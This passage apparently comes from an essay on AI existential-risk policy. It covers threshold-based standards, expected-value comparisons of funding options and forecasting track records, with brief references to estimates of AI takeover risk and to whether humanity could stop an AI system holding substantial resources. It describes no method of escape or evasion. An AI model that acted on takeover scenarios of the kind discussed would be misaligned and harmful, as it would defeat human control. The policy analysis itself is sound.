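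Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates and help on balance even if the risk is negligible. Rules for screening synthetic DNA orders are a good example. Ball worked on such rules in the White House and thinks AI makes them more urgent, but they would also help stop a terrorist who wasn't using AI.

A common objection is that this standard favours low estimates, because it doesn't also require policies to be helpful if the risk is high. Suppose a safety test costs $1 billion a year and would remove 2% of the AI risk, with no other benefit. If the risk were 1%, the test would save 1.6 million lives in expectation. It still fails the standard, because it would achieve nothing if the risk were negligible. Any policy with a cost and no benefit apart from reducing AI risk would fail for the same reason. For these policies, an official who follows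 the standard will make the same decisions as one who is certain that the risk is zero.

Narayanan and Kapoor also say that restrictions on AI development are likely to increase existential risk. This doesn't contradict the rest of their argument, because someone can know whether an action raises a risk without knowing how large the risk is. But their claim is about what would cause or prevent an unprecedented event, and they have no better record of similar events to support it than the forecasters have.

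*A case for nuanced risk assessment* replies that society still has to divide its resources between asteroids, climate change and AI. It argues that a solid estimate for a very unlikely event may help less with this than a rich collection of speculative arguments. It also describes how a forecasting community's probability that Russia would invade Ukraine rose from 45% on 28 January 2022 to 70% on 11 February. Russia invaded on 24 February. This shows that judgement can produce useful probabilities for unusual events, though these forecasters could watch troops gather at the border and knew they would soon learn whether they were right.

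Narayanan and Kapoor are right that an official can't defend a costly policy just by announcing her P(doom). Thresholds make her task easier. In the licensing example, she would only have to convince the public that the risk is more than 0.2%, not that it is 5% or 50%. Some people, including many of the superforecasters, would still disagree, but she would need much less agreement than if the policy depended on an exact figure.

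### What a better estimate is worth

A funder who is unsure how high the risk is might pay for research into it. The value of that research depends on how often its results would change her choice. Suppose she thinks there is an 80% chance that the AI risk is 50% and a 20% chance that it is 1%. Her P(doom) is then 40.2%. If she must choose between A and C without learning more, she should choose A, which adds about 0.8 percentage points to the chance of survival, compared with 0.06 for C.

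If she could learn the true level first, there is an 80% chance that she would hear 50% and choose A anyway. There is a 20% chance that she would hear 1% and switch to C, gaining 0.099 points instead of 0.02. The value of the information is

$$0.2 \times (0.099 - 0.02) \approx 0.016 \text{ points}$$

Now suppose that she has two AI projects and knows that one removes 2% of the risk and the other 1%, but not which is which. If she picks one at random, she removes 1.5% of the risk on average. Learning which is better would let her remove 2%, a gain of

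$$0.005 \times 40.2 \approx 0.2 \text{ points}$$

This is about 13 times as much as she would gain by learning the level of risk. The smaller gain is still worth more than a million lives in expectation, so she shouldn't dismiss it. But if both questions would take the same resources to answer, she should find out about the projects first.

The comparison is even more one-sided if the research can be wrong. Suppose a study of the level of risk is right 90% of the time. A low result raises the chance that the risk is low only from 20% to 69%, because the funder started out believing it was probably high. Her P(doom) falls to about 16%, still above the 4.8% threshold, so she chooses A whatever the result, and the study is worth nothing to her. It would have to be right about 98% of the time for a low result to change her choice. A study of the two projects that is right 90% of the time would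 still be worth about 0.16 points.

These results depend on her starting beliefs. If she had thought the low risk was 80% likely and the high risk 20%, learning the risk level would be worth about 0.063 points and learning which AI project was better only 0.054. It would then make sense to study the risk level first, if she could answer both questions equally reliably.

In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, the contest entry that surveyed 42 readers, Bates thought it more likely than not that the risk was below 3%. A funder who used that figure or the headline 1.6% would choose C over A. But the right average for expected gains is the ordinary one, which is just under 10% and favours A. She would therefore gain more from working out which average to use than from another survey.

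Bates recommended preparing one strategy for a high-risk world and another for a low-risk world. Bates also recommended moving resources from estimating the overall probability of catastrophe to answering narrower questions, such as whether humanity could stop an AI system that already had substantial resources. Answering such a question could help us learn both which world we live in and which projects would work.

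Shulman may still be right about the billions of dollars. He was imagining figures that governments and companies would also believe, whereas the funder in these examples is choosing where to spend one grant. On Greenblatt's estimates, the risk of an AI takeover falls by 0.68 percentage points if strong international cooperation becomes one point more likely and almost no safety effort becomes one point less likely. If a credible high estimate persuaded governments enough to cause that shift, it would do more than 40 times as much good as the funder expects from learning the level of risk herself. But it would have to convince people who disagree as much as Tegmark and Ball, and months of paid argument in the 2022 tournament changed few minds.
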